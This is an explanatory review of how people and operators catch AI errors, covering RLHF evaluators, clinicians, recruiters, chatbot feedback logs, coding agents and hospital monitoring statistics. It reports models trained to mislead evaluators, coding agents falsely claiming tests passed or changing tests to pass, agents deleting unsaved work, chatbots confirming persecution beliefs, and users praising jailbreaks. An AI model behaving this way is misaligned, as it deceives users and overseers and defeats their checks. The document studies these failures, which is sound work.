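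RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong outputs. For programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught more of the trained model's wrong answers. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. They usually wrote a few simple tests, and the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests and were harder to read.

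In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the explanation. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages off early in training. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Training under these conditions could make a model's answers more convincing but could hardly make them more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

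The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that RLHF creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has made models in live products misleading. The experiment is better evidence that evaluators miss wrong answers, because that failure doesn't depend on how the model learned to write them. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too little time to read it all, so like many chatbot users they had to judge partly by how convincing the argument sounded.

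### Clinicians and recruiters who get bad advice

A professional who uses a decision system can usually look at the underlying evidence, such as an X-ray or a CV. In a randomised trial in 13 US states, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI advice. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

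About half of the clinicians also saw images that explained what the model had based its prediction on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images clearly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The accuracy of clinicians who saw them still fell by 9.1 points. That was about two points better than without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance, and even the top of its confidence interval, 7.2 points, would not have offset the full loss. Explanations added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Explanatory images brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically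 significant.

A cited source might be easier to check than a marked-up image. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

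In 48 cases, a physician's initial answer was right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

Checking the citations was sensible. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Checking did not help when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the groups are small. Some physicians may have judged the sources favourably because they already found CORA's answer persuasive.

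Recruiters face a different problem, because a biased shortlist may not contain an obvious mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online and asked them to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The candidates' names and student groups signalled their race, and participants had four minutes to read everything.

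Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the system recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, or only the others, about 90% of participants' choices favoured the recommended group. Less extreme advice had a smaller effect, but participants' choices matched its bias almost exactly. Even participants who later called the recommendations poor were swayed by some of them. Prior hiring experience made no detectable difference.

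Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the advice did not lead participants to choose a worse one. The harm came from the pattern of recommendations, which was hard to see because each participant saw only one set from the most biased system. Someone reviewing a single shortlist would have had the same difficulty.

In a larger European study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Despite their professional experience, the participants followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it.

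### Short tasks and low stakes

The clinicians in these experiments were not treating real patients, and the people who screened résumés did not have to work with whoever they chose. With more at stake, both groups might have checked more carefully. Paying the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not make them reliable, but the rewards were small, at $3 for a correct judgement about an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

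In the sycophancy experiments, flattering replies changed people's views even when the conflict was their own, but less than when they had to imagine one. This hints that stakes matter. The comparison is loose, because the imagined conflicts were ones in which a crowd had already found the poster at fault, and the participants imagining them read a single reply instead of chatting.

Errors can also be harder to catch in real work. Wilson and colleagues chose the four-minute limit because recruiters often have about a minute for each résumé. In the trial of hospital clinicians, half of the AI-assisted cases came with advice from a biased model. A system in use may be wrong far less often, and people may stop checking one that is usually right. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced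 ones when given better AI advice, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

These experiments did not let participants order another test or ask a colleague, as a clinician at work can. People may also learn a system's weaknesses over months of use, but a single session can't show whether they do.

### Reviews that corrected the system

Experts can resist wrong advice when they have a way to check it. When CORA was wrong and the dermatology physicians found no support for its answer in its sources, those who had first answered correctly nearly always kept their answer. They had written down their own answers before seeing CORA's, which may also have made it easier to keep them.

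Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies, an AI system suggested candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list, ignore it or search for other candidates. The researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the equivalent share of men, so a ratio of 1 means that women and men were contacted at the same rate.

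For vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, automatically contacting the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The candidates recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they then found by searching had a ratio of 0.88. The combined ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for vacancies where recruiters skipped the list.

Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the higher ratio may partly reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The comparison also covers everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job, so a ratio below 1 is not always an error. Still, the recruiters' choices from the AI's list were more balanced than the AI's top suggestions for the same vacancies.

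The recruiters' task differed from the résumé experiment in ways that probably helped them. They looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and could go beyond the AI's suggestions, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three people from a list of five. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so the recruiters could make the selection more balanced without noticing that the AI's list was skewed. Kaya and Bogers could see the skew only by combining the gender some candidates had reported with guesses from first names, and comparing totals across thousands of vacancies.

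## What users' ratings and messages reveal about chatbots and coding agents

In everyday use, a chatbot's operator has to infer errors from what users click, write and do.

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating or report, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is what the operator infers from a user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, correcting an answer or abandoning the conversation. Researchers often count even "that's wrong" as implicit when a user types it into the chat, because the user is addressing the chatbot rather than reporting a problem to the company.

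A thumbs-down shows that something displeased the user, but not what. A written report can explain the problem but takes more effort. A correction such as "the meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday" contains the error and the right answer, provided the user is right. Someone who rephrases a request may have received a bad answer or may have worded the first request badly. Abandonment is the hardest to interpret, because users stop sending messages both when they have what they need and when they give up.

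### How often users comment on an answer

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations message by message. Seventy-five came from LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people compare language models, and 34 came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. For each user message after the first, the researchers noted whether the user praised the previous answer, rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction) or asked for something the answer had left out. Asking the chatbot to label an axis on a graph it has just drawn counts as negative feedback under this scheme, since the first graph wasn't quite what the user wanted.

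Feedback is very common under this broad definition. It appeared in 73 of 108 second messages and in 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. Long conversations may contain so much negative feedback because satisfied users have already left.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues got a very different result from their WildChat conversations, where 165 of 179 later messages contained feedback.

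Part of the gap comes from how the studies define feedback. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 messages by hand, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were follow-up questions, some of which Liu and colleagues might have counted as requests for missing information. But counting all of them as feedback would raise the share of messages with feedback only from 18% to about 30%. The rest of the gap may be because Liu and colleagues labelled few conversations, or because Peng and colleagues' model missed some feedback.

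Automatic detectors can miss much of the feedback in users' messages. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on short extracts that all ended in feedback, and it recognised the feedback in 69.2% of them. When it had to label every message in whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better. But the task is also hard for people. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations, and their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

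An operator therefore can't treat the share of messages with negative feedback as the system's error rate. It can still watch for changes in that share if it keeps the detector and the definition of negative feedback fixed. A sudden rise after a software update would be worth investigating even if the detector finds only a third of the complaints.

### Praise for improper answers and complaints about correct refusals

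Users sometimes praise a chatbot for giving them things it should not provide. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score how toxic users' requests were. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than requests chosen at random. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts at "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to get a model to ignore its safety rules and encourages it when it complies.

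Users also complain about correct refusals, but these complaints are a small part of the total. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Peng and colleagues identified about 572 such unjustified complaints while building a set of 186,000 labelled responses, which is roughly 0.3% of the set's size.

Even so few complaints can do damage if a developer trains on them. Peng and colleagues used their data to train reward models like those used in RLHF. The smaller of their two models preferred a correct refusal in 90.4% of test cases when trained with the 572 labels corrected, but in only 28.5% when trained without the correction. The uncorrected version had become better at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless (97.0%, up from 72.0%), apparently because it had learned to favour answering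 almost anything.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Ratings and typed objections cover only the problems that users noticed. To find others, an operator has to examine the conversations, which are private and too numerous for its staff to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a tool called Clio that uses a language model to read conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

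They were looking for conversations that could leave users less able to think and act for themselves. In their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A single conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards, so the study mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. It came in three forms:

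- Reality distortion potential, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential, for example when a user lets Claude decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, for example when a user asks Claude to write a message to a romantic partner and appears to send it unchanged.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form of potential and summarised the relevant behaviour. Software then converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

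The k-means algorithm grouped the summaries by their embeddings. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model then described each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

The researchers could then study the descriptions without opening the conversations. For instance, Clio reduced 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential to 132 descriptions. One described users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude had replied to these users with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Anthropic has also published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

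According to Anthropic's summary of the disempowerment study, about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and one in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential for each form appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

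These figures depend on how accurate the models' ratings were. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test of accuracy on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The descriptions can also be wrong. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that some did not perfectly match the underlying conversations, which is hard to spot from the descriptions alone. But grouping exposed a mistake in the ratings. The researchers had asked for conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority over them, but one group contained users who made Claude call them "Master".

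### High ratings for advice that could do harm

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 of these interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that 79.8% had a thumbs-up. Feedback was much less favourable in the typed messages in WildChat, where negative comments outnumbered positive ones by 17 to one. The models and users differ, but it seems plausible that people complain in the chat to get a better answer and have no such reason to type praise.

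Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential scored above 79.8% for all three forms, which suggests that users did not dislike them. The researchers found a consistent pattern across topics.

The ratings changed when the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted view or acted on the advice. The thumbs-up rate was substantially below 79.8% where Claude had distorted users' actions or value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the rate stayed above 79.8% where users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still believed them and so had no reason to complain.

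The drop in ratings is less informative than it looks because the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are more likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who acted on bad advice and never returned to the chat would not appear among these cases, so the researchers consider their counts of actual harm a likely lower bound. In the December sample, they found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%.

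Timing may also explain a little of the high ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so more of the flagged conversations came from months when ratings were higher overall. Timing could account for at most about four percentage points, because the overall rate did not exceed 83.7% in any month.

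Sharma and colleagues list other limits. Users choose whether to click the rating buttons, and those who do may not resemble other users. A rating applies to a whole conversation, so a positive one may reflect other parts of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, the comparison made in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy. The data also come from a single company's chatbot. Still, the ratings are consistent with the experiments, and the ratings come from people with real problems.

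The rise in disempowerment potential over time is harder to interpret, because it could come from a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rated conversations contain disempowerment potential and another 400 are complaints about basic failures, such as broken code. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the same 100 conversations will make up 17% of the rated conversations instead of 10%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, along with changes in who uses Claude and in how much users confide in it, but do not settle on a cause.

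High ratings for such conversations matter most if developers use them to train models. The researchers tested a preference model, Anthropic's equivalent of a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply, so the model did not favour disempowering answers, as users appear to, but it did not filter them out either.

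### Errors that users catch and errors they miss

Whether a user notices an error depends largely on what they can compare the answer with.

| Error | What the user sees | Likely trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or ignored instruction | An answer that differs from the request | A correction or a repeated request |
| Code that doesn't run | An error message | The error message, pasted into the chat |
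| Unnecessary refusal | No answer | A complaint, much like one about a correct refusal |
| Plausible falsehood | A fluent answer | None, unless the user knows better or checks |
| Flattery | Agreement with their own view | Often a thumbs-up |
| Advice that causes harm later | Advice that seems useful | None, unless the user comes back |

Users can check the first three against their own request or a running program, but they often can't recognise a plausible falsehood without already having the knowledge they asked for. An operator that fixed only what users complained about would gradually remove the errors at the top of the table and leave those at the bottom.

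Some users, however, do know the subject. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on users' reactions, scored 65.6% on a test of choosing correct answers, compared with 64.4% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The researchers suggest that it did well because people object to long answers that are wrong. They also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model. Complaints therefore contain information about accuracy, especially when they come from many people, although they can't reveal a falsehood that everyone believed.

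### Extra checks on coding agents

A coding agent's work is easier to check than a chatbot's advice, because developers can run and test it. Developers can also stop the agent while it is working, and version-control software records which changes they kept or reverted. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, sorts their pushback into four kinds: correcting the agent, rejecting what it did, interrupting it, and redirecting it to another approach.

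*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers interrupt coding agents or push back on their output. Its data, updated in September 2026, cover almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its output in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

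Users pushed back after almost every second turn, but much of this was probably a normal part of getting the work done rather than a sign that the agent had failed. A language model that rated the sessions for overall success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, and the average score was 73.2. However, sessions that developers abandoned may be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

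Developers also give feedback, without extra effort, when they keep or discard an agent's code, although the code they keep can still be faulty. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a set of changes that a developer saves to the project. Most of the rest was code that developers chose not to keep. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's code was committed, compared with 55.9% when developers and agents wrote the code together.

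The vibe-coded commits were also less secure. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of security flaws, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written code and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Developers may have kept more of the agent's code partly because they looked at it less closely. The survival figure also measures only what lasted until the commit, so code that a developer reverted a week later would still count as kept.

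In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to search for breakdowns that developers had objected to. It flagged 29,896, but only 16,118 (53.9%) remained after a second pass in which it checked each one against the evidence. In some of the rejected cases, the model had flagged the agent's behaviour although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining cases to be genuine.

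The most common failure, in 38% of cases, was breaking an explicit instruction, such as a request to make only a minimal change. The agent misunderstood what the developer wanted in 27% of cases, misreported its work in 23%, and wrote faulty code in 18%. Misreporting included falsely saying that tests had passed or that it had deployed a program. A case could fall into several categories. In nine in ten cases, the developer lost only time or trust. Eleven cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project.

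Misreporting weakens the main advantage of coding agents, because a developer who reads "all tests passed" may not run the tests. Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than honest reports, which are harder to measure. Their count includes only the false reports that developers noticed and objected to. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce searched the SWE-chat data for misbehaviour and found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions.

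Automatic checks help most when the agent sees the result directly. Only 9% of the failures in Tang and colleagues' data had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent corrected 3% unprompted, and 91% required pushback from the developer. For malformed commands and similar slips, which usually produce an immediate error message, agents corrected 20% themselves.

The logs do not include failures that developers handled without telling the agent. Someone who spots a small mistake in the code may fix it in the editor because that takes less time than explaining it. Tang and colleagues point out that minor coding errors are therefore more likely to be missing from their data than broken instructions, which developers tend to complain about. The developers in both studies had also chosen to share their sessions, and people working on private company software may behave differently.

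Developers also watch agents less closely as they gain experience. Claude Code normally requires permission for certain actions, but users can approve everything in advance. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study. These developers have no chance to reject a bad step, so the operator loses rejections as a signal as well.

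Someone can check an agent's finished work carefully and still miss a failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many failures are visible only in an agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning, its actions and their results. For example, an agent could make a failing test pass by changing the test, and the developer would see only that the test had passed. Huo and colleagues expect the same difficulty outside programming. An agent that handles a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other software, and if it misread one document early on, the error could affect every later step.

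## Statistical monitoring and hospital validation studies

Developers can tell a coding agent when its work is wrong, but patients and loan applicants can hardly object to risk scores they never see, so the hospital or bank has to detect failures statistically. It can check whether the model's inputs, outputs or confidence have changed, which doesn't require knowing what happened to the patients or borrowers, or it can wait for those outcomes and compare them with the predictions.

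### Checks that need no outcomes

Lenders often measure drift in a model's inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bands, for example by income, and compares each band's current share of applicants (a) with its share when the bank first tested the model (e):

PSI = the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e).

The index is 0 if the shares have not changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the shift is unimportant, and a value above 0.25 means it is large.

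| Income band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 55% | 0.25 × ln(0.55 / 0.30) = 0.15 |
| Middle | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.05 |
| High | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.20) = 0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.27 |

In this hypothetical example, the PSI would set off an alarm, but there may be nothing wrong. The bank may have just opened a branch near a university, and the model may predict repayment as accurately for students as for other applicants. The PSI can also stay at 0 during a real failure. If a large local employer is about to close, applicants may report the same incomes as before although twice as many of them will default. The link between income and repayment has changed, but the PSI does not measure it.

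A bank could instead use a significance test, which checks whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. The result depends heavily on the number of applicants. Among 100,000 applicants, a rise in the low-income share from 30% to 31% is about seven standard errors, so the test would flag it even though it hardly matters. With only 100 applicants, a rise from 30% to 38% could easily be chance. A bank that tests 50 inputs every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect two or three false alarms a month even when nothing has changed.

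Operators can also watch the mix of outputs, such as the share of loans a model approves or the share of requests a chatbot refuses. The pandemic produced a shift of this kind in the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many.

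The researchers did not test whether the model had become less accurate, and the jump alone does not prove that it had. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of patients instead of 9%. But daily alerts also rose to 1,363, and counting alerts can't show whether the extra 410 came from sicker patients or from mistakes.

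A fault can also leave the overall statistics unchanged. For example, a software error could swap the recorded incomes of pairs of loan applicants. The distribution of incomes would not change, and the bank might still approve 60% of applicants. Checks on the income distribution and approval rate would then miss the error, even though the bank would be lending to many of the wrong people.

Some operators estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores, which can warn them of a decline before anyone checks its outputs. Suppose a model reads scanned insurance claims and gives a probability that each reading is correct. In January it gives a probability of 95% for 600 of 1,000 claims and 70% for the other 400, so the operator can expect 0.95 × 600 + 0.70 × 400 = 850 correct readings, or 85%. In February the insurer introduces a new form, and the model gives 95% for only 400 of 1,000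 claims and 70% for the other 600, so the estimate falls to 80%.

This works only while the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. If the new form also makes it wrong on one in five of those claims, its real accuracy is 74%, but the estimate is still 80%. The estimate can also be too low, if the unfamiliar form reduces the model's confidence on claims it still reads correctly. The operator needs some correct answers to find out which has happened. An insurer can get them by having staff read a sample of claims, but a bank can't learn from a review of refused applications whether those applicants would have repaid their loans.

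### Adding up small deviations

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can compare them with the predictions, but the results for any one week are noisy. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. In a simple form,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the amount by which week t's result exceeds what the operator expected, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the total S starts at 0. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. Because the total never falls below 0, a long run of good weeks can't offset a later deterioration.

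For example, a hospital expects ten readmissions a week among patients whom its model rates as low-risk, and chooses k = 2 and h = 8. From week 3, a fault raises the true average to 14.

| Week | Readmissions | Excess over 10 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 13 | 3 | 9 (alarm) |

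No single week is alarming, since chance would produce 15 or more readmissions in about one week in twelve. The chart detects the problem in the sixth week of the fault. It could take far longer to detect a fault that added only one readmission a week, because that increase is smaller than the allowance.

The hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the limit, but it would then take longer to detect real faults. Doubling h to 16 would lengthen the average wait for a false alarm from roughly two years to several decades, and the average delay in catching this fault from about five weeks to about nine. A hospital with dozens of charts may need the higher limit to keep the total number of false alarms manageable. The four extra weeks would mean about 16 more readmissions among patients whom the model had wrongly rated as low-risk. If the hospital counts readmissions within 30 days, it also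 has to wait a month for each week's figure.

### Watching only the untreated patients

A CUSUM chart can mislead when treatment alters the outcomes it tracks. Monitoring only untreated patients to avoid this can also mislead, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Clinicians mostly treat patients with high predicted risk, so the untreated group consists largely of people with low predicted risk, and its make-up changes as clinicians gain or lose trust in the model.

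For example, a hospital might have 100 patients with a 40% risk of some event and 900 with a 5% risk. The model predicts the event for the first group and not for the second. At first, clinicians treat half of the high-risk patients. Among the untreated, the model is wrong about 30 of the 50 high-risk patients and 45 of the 900 low-risk ones, an error rate of 7.9%. Later, clinicians trust the model more and treat 90 of the high-risk patients. The model is now wrong about six of the ten left untreated and the same 45 low-risk patients, an error rate of 5.6%. It appears to have improved, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. If clinicians lost trust in the model and treated fewer high-risk patients, it would appear to get worse, which could set off a false alarm.

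The solution that Feng and colleagues propose is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, 40% of the untreated high-risk patients have the event in both periods, so a chart that follows this figure stays level. The researchers prove that such monitoring is valid under either of two conditions:

- Conditional exchangeability, the counterpart of the missing-at-random assumption in lending: among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If clinicians use other recorded facts besides the model's score, the chart has to take those into account.
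- Time-constant selection bias: clinicians may use information that nobody recorded, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

In symbols, the second condition is

E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, untreated] = b(q),

where Y(0) is the outcome without treatment, q is the predicted risk, and the gap b(q) does not change. For instance, doctors may spot and treat the sickest patients with a given score, so that the true risk is 40% but only 30% of those left untreated have the event. If the true risk rises to 50% and the figure for untreated patients rises to 40%, the chart shows the correct ten-point increase even though both of its levels are too low.

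A hospital can't fully check either condition, because it never sees Y(0) for the patients it treated. The second would fail if clinicians began to doubt the model and relied more on their own observations. Feng and colleagues simulated this and found that, in the worst case, the chart's power to detect a real change fell by 30%. They consider that case unlikely, since clinicians would have to change their behaviour just as the model deteriorated.

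The same paper tests whether too much trust in the model delays an alarm. In its simulation, over-trusting clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, whom the model flags, the delay grew substantially because clinicians had treated nearly all the patients whose outcomes could have revealed the change. When risks changed equally at both ends of the scale, over-trust made little difference and may even have shortened the delay. One remedy mentioned in the paper is to withhold the model's recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

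Regular retraining can also delay an alarm, though this is not always a bad sign. After a small simulated change, a continually retrained model set off the alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because it had adapted before enough evidence accumulated on the chart.

Feng and colleagues also tried their method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They used data up to May 2019 to build a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, and started the monitoring in mid-December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020. The chart's total had begun to climb in May 2020, so the detection delay was probably about half a year. The alarm did not identify the cause, and there were several possible ones: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's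 health. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm alone would be only moderate evidence of a fault, but its timing makes a real change more believable.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Drift tests and CUSUM charts detect change, so they can miss a model that was weak from the start. Finding this weakness requires external validation, in which people other than the developer test the model on data from a place that uses it. The best-known case is the sepsis model whose alerts multiplied during the pandemic. Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated it with records from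 three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

Researchers usually summarise a sepsis model's accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

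In an early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) found version 1 moderately accurate in a group of five hospitals, and better than the warning system they already had. University of Michigan researchers reported a much less favourable result in 2021, after examining 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an AUROC of 0.63. The model sent an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute.

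Epic disputed the study, arguing in a statement quoted by Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of cases, would miss even more. Raising the threshold also would not change the AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but it would have required alerts in almost 7,000 hospital stays.

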